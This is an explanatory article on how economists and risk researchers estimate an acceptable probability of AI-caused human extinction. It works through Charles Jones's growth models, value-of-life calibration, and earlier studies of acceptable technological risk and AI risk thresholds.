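# Inferring acceptable existential risk from AI: calibrated utility models and direct questions

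## What an acceptable-risk number means and two ways to get one

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the probability that AI causes human extinction. Many people who warn of this risk also expect AI to bring large benefits, such as faster economic growth, new medicines and longer lives. An acceptable-risk number is the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in exchange for those benefits. Researchers can estimate it by asking people directly what chance they would accept. They can also calibrate an economic model, which means fitting it to evidence about how much people value their lives and incomes, and then solve for the chance at which the benefits stop being worth the risk.

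An acceptable-risk number is the highest chance of extinction someone would accept for the benefits of AI, so it depends on how much they value those benefits. A forecast is their estimate of how likely extinction is. Deciding whether to go ahead requires both. Two people who forecast a 10% chance of extinction can still disagree about going ahead if one would accept up to 5% and the other up to 30%.

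### The gamble and its break-even point

Suppose society faces the choice once, for everybody. If it declines AI, life goes on much as before: incomes grow at their usual pace and people die at the usual rate. Write U(without) for how good that path is. If it takes AI, every human dies with probability δ, and with probability 1 − δ everyone gets a better life, worth U(with). The economist Charles Jones set up the choice in this way for a growth model (Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*). The gamble is worth taking as long as

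(1 − δ) × U(with) > U(without)

and the break-even probability, δ*, is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal:

δ* = 1 − U(without) / U(with)

δ* is also called the tolerance. A person with a tolerance of 5% would be indifferent between the world without AI and a world with AI that carries a 1-in-20 chance of extinction and a 19-in-20 chance of the better life.

The formula uses expected utility, the standard rule in economics for choices under risk. Utility is a number for how well off a person is, and a utility function gives this number for each level of consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses in a year. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 4 and 10 has an expected utility of 7, so under this rule the toss is better than a sure 6 but worse than a sure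 8. In the AI gamble, extinction adds nothing to the sum because death has a utility of zero.

Setting the utility of death at zero is a convention, which Jones calls a free normalisation. A utility scale has no natural starting point, and adding the same constant to every outcome, including death, changes no choices. With death at zero, life must have positive utility, or people would be no worse off dead. How far above zero it lies is a fact about what people value.

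Most problems in economics never raise this issue. A household that decides how much to save is alive under every option, so any constant in the utility of being alive cancels out. Only the slope matters, that is, how much an extra dollar adds. In a gamble with extinction the constant stays in. The same formula, rearranged, makes this easier to see:

δ* = [U(with) − U(without)] / U(with)

The numerator is the value AI adds to life, and the denominator is the difference in value between the better life and death. If being alive is worth more by the same amount with and without AI, the numerator stays the same, the denominator grows, and δ* falls. Calculating δ* therefore requires knowing how much people value being alive as well as how much they value extra income.

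### Value of life, curvature and discounting

Evidence on the level of utility comes from the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with perhaps 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth around $250,000. Dividing this by annual consumption per person, around $40,000, gives the value-of-life ratio, v, which he rounds to 6. In symbols, v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into money, and dividing by c converts that money into years of consumption.

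Suppose utility is logarithmic, u(c) = ū + ln c, where ū is a constant for how good life is at today's standard of living and c is consumption as a multiple of today's. With log utility, v equals u(c), so v = 6 means that a year of life today has a utility of 6. Now suppose AI would raise everyone's consumption tenfold, immediately and permanently, and that nothing would change without it. Utility with AI would be 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3. The break-even probability is 1 − 6/8.3, so a person with these values would accept up to about a 28% chance that everybody dies in return for a tenfold rise in living standards. That figure falls to 16% if v is 12 and rises to 43% if v is 3, although an extra dollar adds the same utility in all three cases.

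Curvature, written γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Another $1,000 a year matters more to someone who lives on $2,000 than to someone who lives on $200,000, and γ determines how much more. Log utility is the case γ = 1, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Utility then grows without limit, so a large enough rise in consumption would justify almost any risk. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility never passes a certain maximum. With γ = 2 and everything else as in the example, the tenfold rise justifies a risk of 13% instead of 28%, and infinite consumption would justify only 14%. Economists call this family of utility functions CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion.

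The example held incomes constant in the world without AI, but they would keep rising. Someone who turns AI down would therefore still get part of the gains, but later. How much those later gains count depends on the effective discount rate, R, the rate at which future welfare is marked down. R equals pure time preference (roughly, impatience) minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births lower it because more people will be alive to enjoy the future, and deaths raise it. At R = 2%, welfare 35 years from now counts half as much as welfare today. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year with or without AI and that, as before, AI gives a single tenfold jump and utility is logarithmic. The acceptable risk is then 25% at R = 2% and 22% at R = 1%. A more patient person gives more weight to distant decades, when people would be rich even without AI, and so has more to lose from extinction.

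### Reading risk from behaviour, and asking

Both methods come from the study of technological risk in the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers and psychologists wanted to know how safe a power station or an aircraft had to be.

In 1969, Chauncey Starr estimated acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerate. He assumed that national accident records reveal patterns in the deaths a society tolerates from technology, and that these patterns are stable enough to predict what it will tolerate next. Otway and Cohen (1975) went back through his analysis in *Revealed Preferences*. Starr began with miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their wages. He then estimated the risks and benefits of a range of voluntary activities and of others he classed as involuntary, including electric power and commercial aviation. The two groups fell on separate curves about a factor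 of 1000 apart, so he inferred that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also noticed that as car travel became nearly universal, its death rate settled just below the death rate from disease, and he suggested that people judge other risks by comparing them with disease.

Starr's results did not hold up when Otway and Cohen refitted the curves to his data. Much of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work, so they subtracted a basic $2.00 an hour, and the cubic relation between risk and pay became almost linear. The voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8 better than a power of 3. The involuntary curve had four points, one of which (natural hazards) had no benefit figure and so didn't belong on the graph. Without it, the other three gave a sixth power. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risk crossed, which left little support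 for the factor of 1000 between them. Starr had also put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, when an equally defensible method gave $100. He had hedged his results, and Otway and Cohen thought other people were relying on them too heavily.

They also objected more generally that accident statistics record how large a risk was, while people decide based on how large they think it is, given the information they have. And people adopt technologies for reasons, such as prestige, that have little to do with physical danger.

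Calibrated models of AI risk keep Starr's idea that behaviour reveals values, and his miners are an early case of the wage evidence from which economists now estimate the VSL. Starr, however, could calculate accepted death rates from deaths that had already happened. There is no record of extinction gambles that humanity took and found acceptable, so modellers have to start from small trades between money and personal danger and use a utility function to extrapolate to a large risk for everyone at once. Otway and Cohen's doubts apply to the starting point, and the extrapolation adds a much bigger assumption than any that Starr made.

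In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people directly about acceptable risk ("How Safe is Safe Enough?"). They gave members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies that ranged from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with nearly the same wording (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Some participants rated each item's total benefit to society and others its total risk of death, on a scale where the lowest item got 10. Everyone then judged whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one that is "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth the cost. Dividing an item's perceived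 risk by the factor gave its acceptable risk. In 2013, for example, participants who had rated risks gave motor vehicles a 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

In the 1978 study, half of the judgements were that an item should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. This is a problem for Starr's approach, which treats the risks a society lives with as the risks it accepts. Perceived risk was not significantly related to perceived benefit, but acceptable risk was weakly correlated with it, at 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. People accepted more risk where they saw more benefit.

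That last finding matters most for trading extinction risk against prosperity, but Fox-Glassman and Weber failed to replicate it with 75 usable participants recruited online. The participants' rankings of the 30 items by risk and by benefit closely matched those of 1978 (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.91). However, the correlations between benefit and acceptable risk were now slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, and participants judged the present risk acceptable in 66% of cases. They gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average wanted hardly any change in that risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that many of the risks really had fallen since the 1970s, but they note that the League's members may have held stricter standards. With a sample this small, it is hard to be confident either way. Still, people seem to agree fairly well about which things are dangerous and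 much less well about how much danger a benefit is worth.

The 1978 questionnaire also asked about nine qualities of each risk, such as whether people take it on voluntarily, whether it is new, and whether it kills many people at once. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation. Extinction by AI would score high on both. Survey respondents can let that influence their answers, but the break-even formula includes only probabilities and utilities, with no term for dread, so the two methods could disagree even if both were carried out perfectly. Starr's work and that of Fischhoff and his colleagues produced death rates and scores on a relative scale, not break-even probabilities. A later survey asked Australians directly about AI.

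### The demand for a number in AI policy

Regulators of other dangerous industries already express acceptable risk as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators typically have to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

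Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose the same for the most capable AI systems. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Until then, companies had mostly set capability thresholds, which name things a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Capabilities are easier to test, but a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk anyone has accepted. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. The American standards institute NIST recommends that companies define "risk tolerances" but offers little guidance on how.

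A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, and a numerical limit fixed in advance makes that harder. Measuring risks in the same units would also let the company compare, for example, cyberattacks with biological weapons and allocate its safety effort accordingly. But Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and that a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce low ones. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which companies would mainly rely on for now. They don't propose a specific limit, because they regard regulators as the most legitimate people to choose one, and they call for a discussion of what risk society is willing to accept.

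A break-even probability could inform that choice, but it would be a poor threshold as it stands. At δ* the gamble is exactly as good as having no AI, so a society that accepted that much risk would gain nothing on balance. If waiting a few years would make the technology safer, the sensible limit is lower still. A break-even probability also covers the whole venture, while a company decides model by model whether to train or release. A total tolerance of 5%, spread evenly over fifty such decisions, leaves about 0.1% for each, and present estimates of AI risk are too imprecise to support such a fine distinction.

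## Deriving the break-even probability from a growth model

Jones uses two models to work out how much risk is acceptable. In the first, simpler one, society chooses how many years to run AI, and each year adds both growth and danger. In the second, society takes the whole risk at once, as in the gamble described above. Only the second model gives a break-even probability, but the first shows more directly why curvature matters so much.

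### Choosing how many years to run AI

Suppose that while AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g and the extinction rate is δ per year. (In the one-time model, δ is a single probability instead.) After T years of AI, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). At g = 10% and δ = 1%, ten years of AI multiply consumption by about 2.7 and leave about a 90% chance of survival.

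Jones simplifies the problem by assuming that all the growth and all the danger arrive immediately. Survivors then consume the same amount forever, and if society never runs AI, consumption stays at c₀. T therefore measures, in years, how intensively society uses AI.

A social planner, the imaginary decision-maker whom economists use to ask what would be best for everyone, picks T to maximise expected utility:

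e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

N is the number of people and ρ is the rate of pure time preference. Dividing a constant yearly utility by ρ gives its discounted sum over an infinite future.

Now suppose the planner considers running AI for one more year. With probability δ everyone dies, which costs each person u(c) in every future year. If they survive, consumption rises by g × c, and each extra dollar adds u′(c). Running AI for longer is worth it as long as

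δ × u(c) < g × c × u′(c)

and the planner should stop when the two sides are equal. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = g/δ

The left side is the value-of-life ratio. The right side, which Jones calls the AI benefit-cost ratio, is the growth from AI per unit of existential risk.

Suppose v = 6, the value for the United States. At δ = 1%, another year of AI puts 1% of every future year of life at risk. Since a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the expected loss is worth 6% of a year's consumption. The benefit is 10%, so AI is worth running. At δ = 2% the expected loss is 12%, and the planner should never start. Population and time preference don't affect the rule, because a larger population has both more lives to lose and more people to enjoy the growth, and a more patient planner gives more weight to both.

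If AI is worth starting, it doesn't stay worth running forever. People get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and their lives become worth more relative to their consumption. So v rises, and the planner stops when it reaches g/δ. How quickly that happens depends on γ. With CRRA utility,

u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ is anything else

and dividing u(c) by u′(c) × c gives

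v(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), if γ is above 1

Count today's consumption as 1 and choose ū so that v is 6 today. Then ū is 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3, and the value-of-life ratio at any later level of consumption is 6 + ln c, 7c − 1 or 6.5c² − 0.5 respectively. Setting v equal to g/δ and solving for consumption gives the level at which the planner should stop:

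c* = e^(g/δ − ū), if γ = 1

c* = [(g/δ + 1/(γ−1)) / ū]^(1/(γ−1)), if γ is above 1

The number of years is T* = ln(c*)/g, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−δT*).

Jones uses g = 10% and δ = 1%, so v has to rise from 6 to 10. Under log utility, ln c must reach 4, so consumption must grow to e⁴, about 55 times today's level. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction is 33%. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, so the planner stops after a 57% rise in consumption. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction.

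| Curvature (γ) | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 54.6 | 40.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870 and is roughly 55 times that of the poorest countries today. With log utility, the planner would accept a 1-in-3 chance of ending humanity for another 55-fold increase in income.

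If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the benefit-cost ratio is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner never uses AI at any of the three values of γ. The planner uses AI today only if δ is below g/v, or about 1.7% a year. Under log utility, doubling the assumed danger therefore reduces the planner's use of AI from 40 years to none, and nobody can measure that danger to within a factor of two.

Under log utility, total risk rises as AI becomes safer, because substituting the solution for T* gives δT* = 1 − 6δ/g. At δ = 0.5% a year, the planner runs AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50%, and as δ approaches zero the total approaches 63%. Log utility never levels off, so the planner responds to safer AI by running it long enough to offset the gain in safety. With γ = 2 this hardly happens, and the optimal total risk never exceeds 5.4% for any g and δ, as long as v is 6 today. The conservative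 γ = 2 result is therefore much more robust than the 33%.

The risks in the table are optimal amounts, at which the planner is strictly better off than without AI. The break-even probability is the total risk from running AI for so long that society would have done just as well to leave it alone. At δ = 1%, this takes about 95 years if γ = 1, with a total risk of 61%, and about 10 years if γ = 2, with a total risk of 9.5%. The most risk that society would tolerate in this model is therefore roughly twice what it would choose.

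People also differ in how much they consume, and v depends on consumption. With γ = 2, someone who lives on half of average American consumption has a value-of-life ratio of 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. Even at δ = 2%, they would want about five years of AI, while the average American would want none. At twice the average, v is 13, and AI wouldn't be worth starting even at δ = 1%. Jones concludes that poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, should be more willing to gamble than the rich. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he also raised the question of who is deciding. He said the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so may take gambles that the average person would refuse.

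### Taking the risk once

The years-of-use model leaves out the growth that would happen without AI, and its answer depends on a made-up yearly risk. Jones's one-time model includes ordinary growth in the world without AI and solves for the highest risk worth taking instead of assuming a risk.

Without AI, consumption grows at g₀ = 2% a year and people die at a rate of m₀ = 1% a year. If society adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. If they survive, consumption grows faster and the death rate may fall. Welfare is the sum of everyone's utility over all future time, discounted at the effective rate R = ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m the death rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1%, so R is 2% without AI.

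The sum is easy to work out. With γ above 1, u(c) is a ceiling, ū, minus a shortfall that gets smaller as people get richer. A constant amount that continues forever, discounted at R, adds up to that amount divided by R. The shortfall shrinks by itself at rate (γ−1)g, so it adds up to its present size divided by R + (γ−1)g. With today's consumption and population both counted as 1, this gives

U = ū/R − 1 / [(γ−1) × (R + (γ−1)g)]

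Calculating U with and without AI and putting both into δ* = 1 − U(without)/U(with) gives the break-even probability. For γ = 2, 10% growth and no change in the death rate, the steps are these:

1. The ceiling ū is 7, because utility today is ū − 1 and has to equal 6.
2. A life spent entirely at the ceiling would be worth 7/0.02 = 350.
3. Without AI, the shortfall adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so U(without) = 325.
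4. With AI, the shortfall adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so U(with) = 341.7.
5. δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

In other words, AI adds 16.7 units of welfare and extinction would destroy 341.7, so AI is worth a risk of about 1 in 20. The other entries that Jones reports come from the same formula with different inputs:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, death rate 1% | 10% growth, death rate 0.5% | Singularity, death rate 1% | Singularity, death rate 0.5% |
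|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

He uses γ = 1.01 instead of log utility because the formula has γ − 1 in a denominator. Exact log utility would give 36% rather than 35% for 10% growth.

Jones takes the 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% as confirmation of the years-of-use results, which were 33%, 4% and 2%. Both models show a steep drop between γ = 1 and γ = 2, but the close agreement between the numbers is partly luck, because the earlier ones are optimal risks and these are break-even risks. The break-even risks in the years-of-use model were 61% for γ = 1 and 9.5% for γ = 2. The one-time model gives lower figures because AI brings a fixed growth rate instead of a package of growth and danger, and because people who turn it down still get richer at 2% a year.

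Ten per cent growth is a generous assumption. By the same formula, with γ = 2, the acceptable risk is 1.5% if AI raises growth from 2% to 3%, and 3.2% if it raises growth to 5%. Doubling growth from 10% to 20% would increase the acceptable risk by only one percentage point, to 5.9%. Someone who doubts that AI can produce 10% growth should therefore accept less risk, but someone who expects far more than 10% has little reason to accept much more.

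### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

In the singularity case, consumption becomes infinite at once. With γ above 1, everyone who survives then lives at the ceiling forever, so U(with) is simply ū/R. If the death rate stays the same, the break-even probability reduces to

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/R)

The first fraction is the share of the maximum possible utility that people don't have yet. At γ = 2 and v = 6 it is 1/7, since Americans today have a utility of 6 out of a possible 7. If incomes would otherwise stay constant, a singularity would be worth a 1-in-7 chance of extinction, the 14% from the earlier example.

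The second fraction accounts for the growth people would get without AI. Under ordinary growth of 2% a year, consumption doubles in 35 years and utility rises from 6 to 6.5, then to 6.75 after another 35 years. AI can't raise the ceiling on utility, so it only brings forward gains that ordinary growth would eventually deliver. With R also at 2%, ordinary growth halves the gain from AI, and δ* is 1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%. With γ = 3, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and δ* is 2.6%.

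Growth of 10% a year quickly takes utility most of the way to its ceiling, reaching 6.5 after 7 years and 6.9 after 23. Moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption therefore raises the tolerance only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". This is nearly true at γ = 2 or 3, but not close to log utility, where the same step raises the tolerance from 35% to 93%.

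That 93% depends on a utility ceiling that is far above today's level but takes enormous consumption to approach. At γ = 1.01, the ceiling is 106 and utility today is 6, and people would need about 10³⁰ times today's consumption to close half the gap. At γ = 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with values of γ above 1.

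The ceiling on utility is an extrapolation, since nobody has observed a person living near it. The model calculates ū from v and γ, which both describe how people at present incomes value small changes in money and safety. Choosing γ = 2 implies that an American already has six-sevenths of the highest utility that consumption could ever provide. Anyone who finds this absurd has grounds for a different utility function, although a function with no ceiling leads to the conclusion that Jones finds unappealing.

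### Halving the death rate

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers a case in which AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the model, people face the same death rate at every age, and the reduction takes effect as soon as society adopts AI.

A lower death rate reduces the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy the future. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, U(with) becomes 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10), which is 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0. U(without) is still 325. The break-even probability is therefore 1 − 325/458.0 = 29%, about six times the 4.9% from growth alone.

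Almost all of this tolerance comes from the extra years of life. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the tolerance would still be 26%, because the discounted length of a life would rise from 1/0.02 = 50 years to 1/0.015 = 67 years. If each year were worth the same, with no gain in consumption, that increase would justify a risk of 1 − 50/67 = 25%. Curvature barely affects this figure, since a person so rich that extra money is almost worthless can still value extra years as much as ever. The tolerance therefore stays above 25% at γ = 3, where 10% growth alone would justify a risk of less than 2%.

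Jones describes mortality gains as "in the same units" as existential risk. In the years-of-use model, a person's chance of surviving T years would be e^(−(δ+m)T), where m is the ordinary death rate, so only the sum of existential and ordinary risk matters to that person. The summary of his 2023 talk at Markus' Academy, an economics lecture series at Princeton, describes the trade as "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

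Medical gains much smaller than a 200-year life expectancy would also raise the acceptable risk substantially. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, cutting the death rate by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would raise it from 4.9% to 9.7%. A cut of a quarter would raise it to 17%. Modest medical progress can therefore affect the answer more than an infinite increase in wealth. This makes the expected medical benefits of AI one of the most important inputs, but they are also among the least certain, and Jones has no evidence for any particular figure.

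One possible objection is that the high risk tolerance depends on population growth. Births continue at the same rate in the model while deaths fall, so population grows faster with AI than without it, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility counts the extra people as a benefit. Jones responds with an example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed number of years. With no discounting, welfare is proportional to (1 − δ) times the length of a life, so doubling that length would justify a risk of up to 50%. Population also doubles in this example but then stops growing, so the high tolerance doesn't depend on permanently faster population growth.

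The objection also loses force if one considers only people who are alive now. Jones specifies only that ρ − b is 1%. This fits a planner who cares about future births, but it fits equally well someone who ignores them, has a time preference of 1% and faces a 1% chance of dying each year. That person would accept a 29% risk for the same reasons, but this depends on treating extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now living.

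People who reject the 29% are most likely to disagree with Jones about whether extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths. In his models, a certainty that 10% of people will die is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone will, because each person faces the same danger either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. In his slides on a later paper by Jones, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals (Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*). If extinction is much worse, the chance of extinction and the death rate are no longer in the same units, and the mortality result weakens.

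*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains models designed to count only the interests of existing people, and it also accounts for progress in AI safety, discounting and changes in quality of life. In these models too, accepting a high probability of catastrophe is often worthwhile. The mortality result therefore does not depend on Jones's particular growth model, although both analyses rely heavily on how they value the lives of people who would otherwise die anyway.

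Giving more weight to the future doesn't reverse the mortality result either. In one of Jones's cases with a lower discount rate, the acceptable existential risk rises above 90%.

### The working paper and the published article

All the figures so far come from Jones's November 2023 working paper or from calculations with its formulas. The September 2023 draft has the same numbers in its tables. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 (Jones 2024, *The AI Dilemma*), and Jones's later summaries agree with the working paper except in one place.

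In slides for a talk at the IMF (Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*), Jones reports that people with high living standards should take only a small risk for growth, but a risk of about 25% to halve mortality. His August 2025 slides repeat the 25% and give 33% for log utility (Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). They put the cutoff at "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3, which matches the working paper's 1.9% for γ = 3 but not its 4.9% for γ = 2.

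Getting 2% at γ = 2 from the working paper's formula would require raising v from 6 to about 16, or lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to less than 0.5%. Either the published article uses different inputs or Jones was summarising loosely, and his slides include no calibration that would settle it. His 2024 remarks to SIEPR, that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more, are closer to the working paper. The 4.9% figure is safer to use because it follows from inputs Jones has stated, but the published version may not confirm it.

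### What Jones claims for the numbers

Jones's models are meant to show how the acceptable level of risk changes with the assumptions. He writes that the paper is not meant to give a sharp answer on whether to shut AI down, and he told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive.

He calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". His 10% growth rate is deliberately generous to AI, since American growth has averaged 2% a year for 150 years. In a standard model where growth comes from research, reaching 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times faster than it does now. AI systems that can do research might make that possible, but this is an assumption.

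The forecast to compare with δ* is the chance of extinction *given* an AI that can deliver 10% growth. Jones points out that the benefits and the dangers probably go together, because an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to be an existential threat. Someone who puts the overall risk at 2%, mostly because they doubt that AI will ever be that powerful, might put the risk from such an AI at 10%. At γ = 2 they should turn down the gamble, because 10% is above the cutoff, even though 2% is below it.

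The model also assumes that society has to decide now. Jones notes that his calculations apply once waiting can no longer lower the risk. Before then, waiting can be much better than adopting AI immediately. Suppose that γ is 2, that AI would bring 10% growth with no change in the death rate, and that the risk is 4% today but would be 1% after ten years of safety research. A 4% risk is below the 4.9% cutoff, and adopting AI now is worth 0.96 × 341.7 = 328.0, compared with 325 for never adopting it. But waiting ten years, with the ordinary 2% growth in the meantime, is worth 333.4, so its gain over never adopting AI is almost three times the gain from adopting it now.

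Lashkari points out that the models use a single known probability of disaster, though nobody knows the true figure. People who dislike that kind of uncertainty might base their choice on the worst probability they consider plausible. Lashkari also notes that society would learn more about the danger as it adopted the technology, so it would face a series of decisions rather than one. Both points suggest more caution than a one-time calculation does, although learning might also show that AI is safer than people feared.

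Jones later studied how much to spend on reducing the risk. The value of life that limits the acceptable gamble also makes safety worth paying for. With a VSL of $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. How much society should spend depends on how well the spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0% to 2% and the effectiveness of spending over a wide range. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP, even with no value placed on future generations. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

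## Setting the value of life

Jones's break-even probabilities and his estimates of safety spending both depend on a VSL of about $10 million. In the growth model, the VSL enters through the value-of-life ratio, v. If people have 40 years left to live and each consumes about $40,000 a year, v is 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6.

### How economists measure the VSL

Much of the evidence comes from wages. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one pays $1,800 a year more and carries an extra 2-in-10,000 chance of death each year. Workers who take it accept $1,800 for that extra risk, which works out at $9 million per death. Real jobs differ in other ways too, so economists control statistically for the characteristics of jobs and workers to estimate how much pay rises with fatal risk alone. They also study other behaviour, such as whether people buy smoke detectors and how they respond to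 speed limits and seat-belt rules. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021) review these methods in the *Online Appendix* to a paper on the value of life.

Researchers can instead ask people directly. A survey might describe a car feature that cuts a driver's yearly chance of dying from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and ask what the driver would pay for it. An answer of $900 a year implies a VSL of $9 million.

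Reviews of this literature often pool both kinds of estimate. In one review, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2014) put the VSL between $6 million and $10 million, while Robinson and Hammitt (2016) give a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million. A "calibrated" VSL may therefore rest partly on survey answers, which makes calibration less distinct from direct questioning. However, these surveys cover small personal risks, like those people take whenever they drive, rather than extinction.

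Government agencies each use a single value of life in their cost-benefit analyses. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation used $9.6 million and the Environmental Protection Agency used $7.4 million in 2006 dollars (about $8.8 million in 2016 dollars), according to a 2018 working paper by Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour. With 40 remaining years and consumption of $40,000 a year, these values give v = 6.0 and v = 5.5. In 2025, Jones described the values agencies use as "on the order of $10 million or more".

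The economist Orley Ashenfelter has doubts about the whole approach. If dangerous jobs attract people who mind danger less than most, their wages understate what everyone else would demand, and a v based on them is too low. But employers also affect wages. A firm that fears bad publicity from a worker's death might offer more dangerous jobs only at high pay, or spend heavily to avoid offering them, and either would look as if workers placed a high value on their lives. Ashenfelter also points out that people adjust to safety measures, for example by driving faster on safer roads, so a measured change in risk may differ from the change people expected. These errors can bias v in either direction, so it isn't clear whether they make v = 6 too high or too low.

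### From the VSL to the tolerance

The consumption figure affects v as much as the VSL does. In his paper on safety spending, Jones keeps the VSL at $10 million but uses 2023 consumption of $56,000 a person, which makes an average American's remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Spread over 40 years, that gives v = 4.5. Keeping v at 6 with this consumption figure would require a VSL of $13.4 million, close to the top of Robinson and Hammitt's range.

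The table gives break-even probabilities for four values of v, using the formulas from the one-time model with γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2% without AI. The VSL columns assume 40 remaining years.

| v | VSL if consumption is $40,000 | VSL if consumption is $56,000 | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4.8m | $6.7m | 8.7% | 12.5% | 32.2% |
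| 4.5 | $7.2m | $10.1m | 6.3% | 9.1% | 30.2% |
| 6 | $9.6m | $13.4m | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 12 | $19.2m | $26.9m | 2.6% | 3.8% | 27.2% |

When AI only makes people richer, doubling v nearly halves the tolerance. The newer consumption figure alone raises the tolerance for a singularity from 7.1% to 9.1%. The VSL would have to be very high for v to reach 12, so the 3.8% tolerance is an extreme case.

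The values in the last column hardly change because, if AI lengthens lives, a higher value of life raises both the benefit and the harm, and these effects mostly cancel. Someone who expects AI to halve the death rate can therefore ignore most of the dispute about the VSL.

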